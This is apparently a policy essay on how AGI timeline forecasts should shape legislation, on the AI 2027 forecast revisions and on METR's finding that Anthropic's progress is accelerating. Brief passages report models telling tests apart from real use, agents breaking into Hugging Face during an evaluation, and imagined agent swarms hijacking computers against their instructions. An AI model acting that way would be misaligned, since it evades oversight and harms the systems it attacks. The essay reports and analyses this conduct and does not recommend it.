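The percentages in the lower half are easy to misread. The 65% for national governments is Campos's confidence that this strategy is more promising if AGI arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before. It doesn't measure the strategy's chance of success or how much more promising a later arrival would make it.

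His low expectations of national policy have held up better for legislatures than for governments as a whole. He argued that governments act slowly and that a large enough shift in public opinion would probably take more than seven years. By a "strong" policy he meant something like forcing companies to isolate their best models from outside networks during training, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not go that far. In June 2026, however, without passing a new law, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. That doesn't refute his 70% forecast, which was about a lack of strong *positive* effects, because people disagree about whether the intervention did any good.

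Campos advised avoiding publicity because he feared that explaining the danger of AGI would also advertise its power and draw governments into the race. He said this advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI, and he gave it the lowest confidence of any recommendation in the table. Within months, politicians were discussing extinction risk seriously enough to surprise MIRI's staff, so by his own condition the advice no longer applied.

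The record on company self-governance is less favourable to Campos's view. One critic told him at the time that companies accept costly restrictions when a powerful state requires them, and seldom because campaigners ask. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power supports the critic, although it is only one case. Campos's view of large-scale coordination has held up better. He advised anyone whose plan needed a binding international agreement on AGI to start building coalitions immediately, and there is still no such agreement.

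Nobody can yet check Campos's recommendations for the years after 2030. One reader objected to his preference for riskier strategies when AGI is expected early, because a gamble that looks worthwhile if AGI arrives in 2028 can do lasting damage if it doesn't. Campos replied that large funders should plan for the full range of dates while individuals prepare for one. Ord later made a similar argument.

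### Policies that depend on when AGI arrives

A policy can also take effect in time and then last too long. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. If AGI arrives in 2028, China may still be short of chips when they matter most. By 2035, the restrictions will have given China thirteen years of added incentive to build its own chip industry, and could have helped it get ahead. Ord reports that White House officials considered this possibility when they drafted the controls, but were focused on shorter timelines.

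Changing the hardware takes even longer. Campos suggested persuading chip suppliers to build in safety mechanisms, which could let governments enforce limits on how companies train AI. A reader pointed out that engineers would first have to develop the mechanisms, and governments would have to require them. The new chips would then take several years to replace the old ones. Rules that only require companies to report large training runs would avoid much of this delay.

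Forecasts of AGI's arrival can change whether countries want to keep international agreements. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe a "runway" to AGI, a period when researchers have solved the main theoretical problems and a huge engineering project could build it within a few years. Before that period, more money would achieve little. The US could not have built an atomic bomb by 1935 however much it spent in 1932, because physicists did not yet know which problems the engineers would have to solve.

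Countries gain little by breaking an agreement while AGI seems too distant for a crash programme to build it. Once governments believe such a programme could succeed, each has a strong reason to race in case the others do, even if all would be safer cooperating. Levin and Maas warn that this change could be sudden, so an agreement that survives the 2020s might fail when people need it. Campaigners for a pause hope that a nearer date will instead make rival countries afraid of losing control of AGI, and so more willing to cooperate.

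In 2020, Levin and Maas estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme would cost the US about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond the private sector's means. But large technology companies now spend several times that each year between them, mostly on chips and data centres. Governments may therefore first have to decide whether to control companies that have already begun the sprint to AGI.

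### Toner's argument about long timelines

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that the old debate about whether to prepare for AGI had lost its basis. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next thirty years and thought preparing was a waste of time. By 2025 many of the sceptics were predicting human-level AI in ten or twenty years, the same forecast that others had earlier given as a reason to prepare.

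Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, called for better science of AI measurement, interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and alignment. She also wanted independent organisations that can verify companies' claims, more technical expertise in government, and some international consensus on safety. These institutions take years to build, but they help whether AGI arrives early or late, so governments can start without settling which forecast is right.

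Her description doesn't fit every sceptic. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median forecast in the late 2050s, but its answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. If legislators started work today, moved at the speed of the AI Act and then needed a second law to correct the first, they would finish in about 2041. A one-in-five chance that the laws come too late justifies preparation, but not every possible rule.

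Ord compares a minister who ignores such a risk to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor cannot justify planning only for a year without one by saying that this outcome is also credible. He thinks many ministers will be tempted to make the same mistake with AI by planning for whichever plausible date suits them. They also cannot wait for the experts to agree, because the uncertainty may last until AGI is almost here.

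### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work appears slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected when harm comes.

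A forecast date affects how costly it is to wait, though less simply than one might expect. Suppose legislators could start a law now or study the problem for three years first, and the law takes four years and three months to apply, like the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The extra study makes the law too late only if AGI arrives after the early version would have applied but before the later one does. Using the same constant yearly chance as before, the probabilities are:

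| Median forecast for AGI | Chance that waiting three years makes the law too late |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 15% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 14% |
| 30 years | 6% |

The risk is highest when the median is about four years away. With a two-year median, even a law started now will probably come too late, so waiting does less harm. Very early forecasts therefore don't automatically justify starting every kind of law immediately, since the effort may do more good elsewhere.

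The calculation also leaves out how much legislators would learn by waiting. A 15% risk may be worth taking if three years of study would turn a useless rule into an effective one, but even 6% is hard to justify if they would learn little. Governments can reduce the conflict by starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to test models, report incidents and publish safety plans. Those rules cost less if the danger turns out to be distant, and they give legislators better information than forecasts do.

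### Two public arguments about dates

In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said they now expected it in 2026. She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, saying nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next seven-year cycle.

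That November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which dozens of scientists asked her to retract the statement. They objected that it repeated AI companies' marketing and lacked an adequate scientific basis. The heads of those companies had made similar forecasts. In early 2025, for example, Amodei wrote that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

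The scientists had good reason to ask for better sources, since company executives benefit when people believe their forecasts. That interest doesn't make the forecast false, but the phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to test. By late 2026, models were stronger at checkable tasks than at work that calls for judgement, so people could reasonably disagree about whether von der Leyen had been right. She also didn't need such a precise date, because if experts had disagreed about whether the event would happen in 2026 or 2046, she would have had an equally good reason to keep a budget that runs to 2034 flexible.

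The Commission also did not speed up its main AI law in response to the forecast. Nine days after the scientists published their letter, it proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk systems. The delay is compatible with the forecast, because those rules mostly deal with other problems. But the episode shows that a leader can use an early date to justify one policy without applying it to others.

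In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban the next month in a New York Times article, *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that nobody could say what would happen over ten. With no federal plan, the ban would have left the country without state or national rules. He proposed a national requirement that companies publish how they test their most powerful models and reduce the risks.

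A ban starting in 2025 would have ended in 2035, at least five years after Amodei's latest likely date. On the expert panel's forecast, it would probably have ended before AGI arrived. This part of his objection therefore depends on AGI arriving early, but his complaint about the missing national rules doesn't. States can try different approaches and learn from one another whenever AGI arrives, though companies would have to deal with conflicting requirements. Congress could have made the ban less dependent on forecasts by shortening it, or by ending it if models reached a stated level of capability. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

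### Rules triggered by capability

A rule can take effect when a model reaches a given level of capability, whatever the year. For example, a legislature might require outside testing before any company releases a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. If AI progress stalls before that point, no company has to meet the requirement. People who expect such a model next year and people who expect it in twenty years can therefore support the same rule.

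Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a substitute. The EU imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easier to check than a capability, but better algorithms reduce the calculations needed to reach the same capability. CFG cites an estimate that algorithms for language models become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a company could match a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train by using about 3.7 × 10²³, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but this depends on someone noticing the problem and acting on it.

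Direct tests also have weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and a model that behaves differently in the two could pass an evaluation it should fail. Testers can also miss an ability if they don't give the model the right tools or enough time.

Even a perfect test gives only limited warning. Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate on some scale, and the trigger is set below the level that would be dangerous. Then

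*warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / trigger level)*.

If a rule's trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level of capability, capability has to double twice more to reach that level. The government gets two years' warning if capability doubles every year, but only eight months if it doubles every four months, which is about as long as the EU took to amend the AI Act. To get two years' warning at the faster rate, the government would have to set the trigger at 1/64 of the dangerous level, and the rule would then cover many harmless models.

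A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a set capability does not require legislators to forecast when AGI will arrive, but they still have to forecast how fast AI will improve near the threshold. This is easier because they can observe recent progress, though a fast takeoff could make past rates misleading. Inspectors, secure testing facilities and legal powers also have to be in place before a model reaches the threshold, so a government that expects AGI late can agree to the rule and still fail to prepare for it.

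### The US government's actions in June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Reviews begin whenever a company has a new leading model ready, not in a target year.

The government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

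Officials could act this quickly because they already had the legal power under the main export control statute, which Congress passed in 2018. They also did not need to believe that AGI was close, and White House officials had said that it wasn't. This precedent is encouraging for someone who expects AGI within two years, since governments may be able to adapt many existing powers in the same way.

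It is less encouraging as an example of a capability trigger, because a company needs to know in advance what level of capability will lead to a restriction and how to get it lifted. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply a consistent standard. Congress also designed export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, which is a different task from judging whether a model is safe.

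In thirty days, officials could do little more than test a model. If they found a dangerous capability, they could ask the company to delay the model, but they could not write a standard or train new inspectors before the planned release. A review tied to release may also start too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation, not while serving customers. If AI begins to automate AI research, companies will have strong reasons to use their best models internally for months before selling them. A rule for that situation would need to apply during training or at first internal use.

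Another drawback of executive action is that the next president can undo an order as quickly as this one issued it. Under the simple model, someone whose median forecast for AGI is two years away gives about a 48% chance that it will still not have arrived when the next presidential term begins in January 2029. With a ten-year median, the chance is 86%. Even people who expect AGI very soon therefore have reason to want Congress to put early access into law, although the bill might not pass before they expect AGI to arrive.

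## How revised forecasts change arguments and credibility

People who justify a policy by naming a year have to explain the change when the forecast moves. *AI 2027* is a well-documented case. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back by years and then brought them forward by years, and each revision affected how readers judged the original warning.

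In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and his team wanted to follow a plausible scenario through to the end. Such a scenario needs a date for every event, and the team built theirs around the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, 2027, rather than his median, which was later.

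Scenarios of this kind tend to predict events too early. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening on schedule. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step will have all ten happen on schedule, but the chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### The revisions, milestone by milestone

The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace the company's researchers too. The group sets a higher standard for AGI, which must match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

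The table gives medians unless it states a probability. The AGI dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later figures come from the group's three 2026 updates.

| Forecast made in | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 (for a slightly stronger milestone) | | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
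| July–August 2025 | | | Kokotajlo end of 2029, Lifland 2033 |
| November 2025 | | | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both about 18 months earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | |
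| November 2026 | | All authors: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Only comparisons within a column measure a change of mind. Kokotajlo's "December 2030" in January and "2027" in November refer to different milestones, so the gap of three or four years between them doesn't show how far his views moved. His forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by at least a year between August and November, which is still a large change in under three months.

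During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast to later dates, partly because of an argument about how much work would remain after AI mastered the benchmarks. Lifland corrected errors in the group's model, and a new model published in December gave even later dates.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed much of this in April. METR's time horizon was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's coding product had also reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

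Some of the April change came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons simply double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings), or roughly a third of the total shift.

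In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder had each moved by about half a year. They had added two methods to the one based on time horizons, one using how much AI speeds up programmers and the other using AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but less than three months later he had to make another large revision.

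### The January corrections

Around the start of 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. Inc., the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories about the new model. The AI Futures Project replied that several articles wrongly implied it had been confident that AGI or a related milestone would arrive in 2027. Some also attributed the default forecast on its website to Kokotajlo, but that forecast used Lifland's assumptions.

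The articles had also compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can differ from the model's median forecast. Suppose AGI requires two stages of work, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so using both medians gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the median of these totals is ten.

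The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal years very prominently, which made its old and new forecasts hard to compare correctly. It changed the website's default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

Critics were right that Kokotajlo and Lifland had come to expect AGI substantially later, although the corrections make the delay smaller. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new AGI median of December 2030 would wrongly suggest that his forecast had moved by nearly four years.

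The AI 2027 scenario did better than the headlines suggested. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%, but it also listed failures. China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would, and public attention to AI had not risen on the group's chosen survey measure. The estimated speed-up of research from AI was also far behind the predicted pace.

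The people who wrote the scenario also assigned these grades, and they chose which measures to include and how to combine them. Readers can still check individual predictions, which they could not do with a bare statement that AGI will probably arrive around 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The research speed-up, which had lagged far behind the scenario in August, drove the next revision. On 5 November METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly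 Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on several kinds of evidence, only some of which is public. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

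| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |

The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

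METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The narrower analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores and so exaggerated its later progress, in which case much of the apparent acceleration would not be real. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could still argue from public models alone that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress then returned to its earlier rate. The scores of later, unreleased models fit a lasting acceleration better.

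METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

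The evidence Anthropic redacted included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding, although it matters more to a forecast for 2027 than the past rate does.

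Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the increase. The company told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

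### Why the August model had given this under 4%

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. One way to get close to that figure is to take 80% of the increase in the main benchmark analysis:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

This put research automation about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. An acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three versions.

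In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

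Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power stays on its old path, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

*labour speed-up = (algorithmic speed-up)²*.

Researchers would therefore have to work about four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they would need an even larger speedup. Cotra estimates that they would need to work perhaps ten times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty.

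In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled programmers' speed, and that the gain over their old speed was doubling every five months. After three months at that rate, they would work at about 2.5 times their old speed. Even if AI sped up all research labour as much as it did programming, algorithms would improve only about 1.6 times as fast as before. On Cotra's figures, overall progress would then be 1.3 to 1.4 times its old pace. An observed acceleration of 1.7 was far above that range.

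The August forecasters had seen higher estimates, including the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and an experiment by METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this result was biased downwards because the people who expected most from AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose a twofold speed-up as a compromise. If METR's November assessment is correct, he discounted the staff's estimate too heavily.

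The model's failure would be less severe under the lower benchmark estimate. Taking 80% of the increase from 1.0 to 1.4 gives an acceleration from AI of about 1.3. That figure is close to what the August inputs imply and at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what caused the error. In the meantime, they combined several methods. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Projecting the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. Keeping only the August model's simulations that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

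That last result deserves less weight than its precision suggests. If the model's structure is wrong, the few simulations that pass the filter may match November's pace for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly. Nearly all the methods also depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement on a date around 2027 is weaker confirmation than it would be if their evidence were independent.

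### Whether people judge both kinds of revision alike

Critics used the later dates to argue that *AI 2027* had been alarmist, while supporters used the earlier dates of November 2026 to demand immediate action, often a pause. One way to check for bias is to imagine the same evidence pointing the other way.

In January the AI Futures Project objected to articles that treated 2027 as its confident prediction. In November it gave its update a title ending "Will Happen in 2027 After All". The January objection was fair, but it limits how much credit the group can claim now. If 2027 was only the most likely of many possible years, an intelligence explosion that year would be a modest success for the forecast, just as the lack of one would have been a small failure.

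The quality of the evidence matters too. Suppose METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reported that progress had slowed by half, and then let the company remove most of the supporting evidence. Many people who now want urgent action would have asked to see the data before relaxing. They should treat the real report with similar caution, although preparing for a danger requires less proof than dismissing one, because a missed catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm.

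METR was independent in that it controlled its own conclusions, and it disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's incentives are more mixed than critics of company forecasts usually assume. A fast pace impresses investors, but it can also trigger the company's own safety threshold. In its public August report, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, so the public statement was accurate but left out how close the figure was to two.

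Employees of AI companies had been describing this pace for months, so Mowshowitz thinks people should have revised their dates sooner. This is a fair criticism of anyone who already believed the employees, because a person who expects next month's evidence to shorten their timeline should shorten it now. But people who distrusted the companies had good reason to wait for an outside assessment, and it was reasonable for them to make a large revision once they had one.

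Several other forecasters, including Jurkovic, also moved their dates in the following two weeks, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. They were responding largely to the same report, so their agreement should not count as several independent confirmations.

Press coverage again simplified the change. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as early as the next year. A 凤凰网 headline said that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his mind, though the article was more careful and mentioned that Kokotajlo's August forecast had already been early. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company's development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

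A common complaint about AI forecasts is that the predicted date always stays the same distance away. Kokotajlo's record only partly fits this. In November 2020 he put an even chance on humanity passing a "point of no return" by 2030, almost ten years ahead. His median forecast for AGI was four and a half years away in December 2022 and two and a half in January 2025. By January 2026 he had pushed the date back by almost three and a half years, to nearly five years away, a change of mind that the passing of time alone can't explain.

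A receding date isn't always a sign of error, however. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year, as in the simple funding rule, a forecaster whose median is ten years away will still have a median ten years away after a year without AGI. The forecast becomes suspicious if the forecaster predicted fast intermediate progress, didn't see it, and still kept the median ten years away.

### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

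In 2025 the writer Valentine proposed that people worried about AI reconsider their views in 2028. Agreeing on a date makes it harder for people to keep postponing a deadline without admitting a mistake, but how much an uneventful 2027 would count against their views depends on what each of them had predicted.

Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally. Anna gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and Ben gives 5%. If it does not arrive, the probability that Anna's view of AI is the better one falls from 50% to

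0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%.

If it does arrive, the probability rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%. A single missed date should therefore weaken Anna's position without refuting it, while an arrival would nearly confirm it.

When Valentine made the proposal, 2028 was a poor year to test the AI Futures forecasters. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. If Anna had given the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and Ben had given it 3%, its failure to arrive would have lowered the probability that she was right from 50% to 44%. The November revision makes 2028 a much better date for a review, because the group now expects something in 2027 that most sceptics do not.

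People would need to agree beforehand on the milestone and on who decides whether it has been reached. Sceptics should also say what would change their minds, since otherwise only one side has to reconsider. Useful evidence could come before 2028. If METR or another outsider repeated the Anthropic assessment in the spring and found a return to the old pace, that would be strong evidence against a 2027 date.

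Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Because his forecast already allows for 2027 to pass without one, he could face a review in 2028 without abandoning his position.

His demand that plans work for both a 2027 arrival and a later one helps credibility in a similar way. If an organisation tells officials there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2028 and it doesn't arrive, the organisation can still make the same case for preparation, perhaps with a different probability. Had it said 2028 was certain, it would lose credibility with any officials who remembered. Mowshowitz thinks past forecasting failures matter less than what happens next. That is good advice for choosing a plan, but officials who must choose between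 conflicting experts have few better guides than the experts' records.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite. It then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, because it thought this more informative than guessing how governments would respond. Comparisons with its earlier dates are therefore less exact than they appear in the table.

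The choice can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by a given date if nobody intervenes, and a 5% chance if governments or companies impose a serious slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall probability is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%.

If the forecast then frightens people and the chance of a slowdown rises to 60%, the overall probability falls to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. The forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed, but the warning has halved the chance that the date will look right.

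If the slowdown succeeds, nobody will be able to directly check a forecast of what would have happened without it. Critics will be able to point out that superintelligence never came, but that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong. They would be making the same mistake as someone who dismissed an epidemic forecast that assumed no vaccination after a vaccination campaign had stopped the disease.

This condition could also become an excuse, because a forecaster whose date passes can always find some regulation, lawsuit or delayed release and say that people listened. To prevent this, forecasters can state in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as a large cut in the computing power companies spend on research, and how much delay it would cause. The US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June lasted less than three weeks, so it could hardly explain a miss of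 two years. Measurements from before a slowdown also help, because if progress was already behind the forecast when the restrictions began, the restrictions are not the main reason for the miss.

Warnings that AGI is near may also speed its arrival. A government that believes a rival will have superintelligence in two years may spend more to get there first, and investors may put more money into the companies that seem most likely to build it. Evidence for a forecast can have the same effect. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn from the missing details how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence for an early date would make that date more likely. One partial solution is to let more independent evaluators examine the unredacted evidence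 in confidence and publish their own estimates, so the public need not rely on a single team.

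## Short forecasts and the case for slowing development

Many people who expect AGI soon conclude that companies or governments should slow AI development. Some want a pause, which would halt frontier development for a time or until developers meet stated conditions. Others want pacing, which would limit its speed without stopping it. The argument for either has four premises:

1. AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will probably arrive soon.
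2. If development continues at full speed, the methods for keeping that AI safe will not be ready.
3. Companies or governments can slow development without making the danger worse in some other way.
4. People would use the extra time well enough to justify the cost of waiting.

An AGI forecast directly supports only the first premise. The second compares when AGI will arrive with when alignment will be solved, and the forecast gives only the arrival date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a guess of about fifty years for solving alignment. Anyone who accepts that figure has a reason to slow development even if AGI is thirty years away. Someone who thinks current methods are nearly good enough has little reason to slow down, even if they expect AGI next year.

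An early date weakens the third premise in one way and strengthens it in another. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty, so if AGI is a year away, there is time only for cruder measures. But governments and companies are more willing to make large sacrifices when the danger seems close. The fourth premise depends on what researchers could achieve in the time gained, which can't be inferred from an arrival date.

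### The calls of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that his departure had drawn public attention to AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown within days of an employee quitting over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

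*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to a similarly named open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. In November, Paul Christiano gave a more urgent warning in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen. Two weeks later, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

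| Who and when | Expected danger | Request |
|---|---|---|
| AI company employees, open letter | AI companies may be close to automating AI research (no year given) | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing |
| Amodei, 12 September | In 6–12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian ones |
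| Christiano, 16 November | A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | A pause in algorithmic progress until AI companies can protect their models and research secrets |
| Amodei, 30 November | AI could become able to build its successors without people in the near future | A law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing |

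These dates refer to different events. The swarm Amodei feared would control a persistent network of hijacked computers and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it would not need to be superintelligent. He reached his date by imagining the agents from July's Hugging Face break-in with greater abilities and the same disregard for their instructions. Christiano's date was for full superintelligence, which he thinks people would have very little chance of controlling.

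Christiano and Amodei both think something terrible could happen within a year, but only Christiano asks for a pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of powerful AI are large, and that companies can build it safely if they take enough care. They therefore disagree mostly about the second and third premises.

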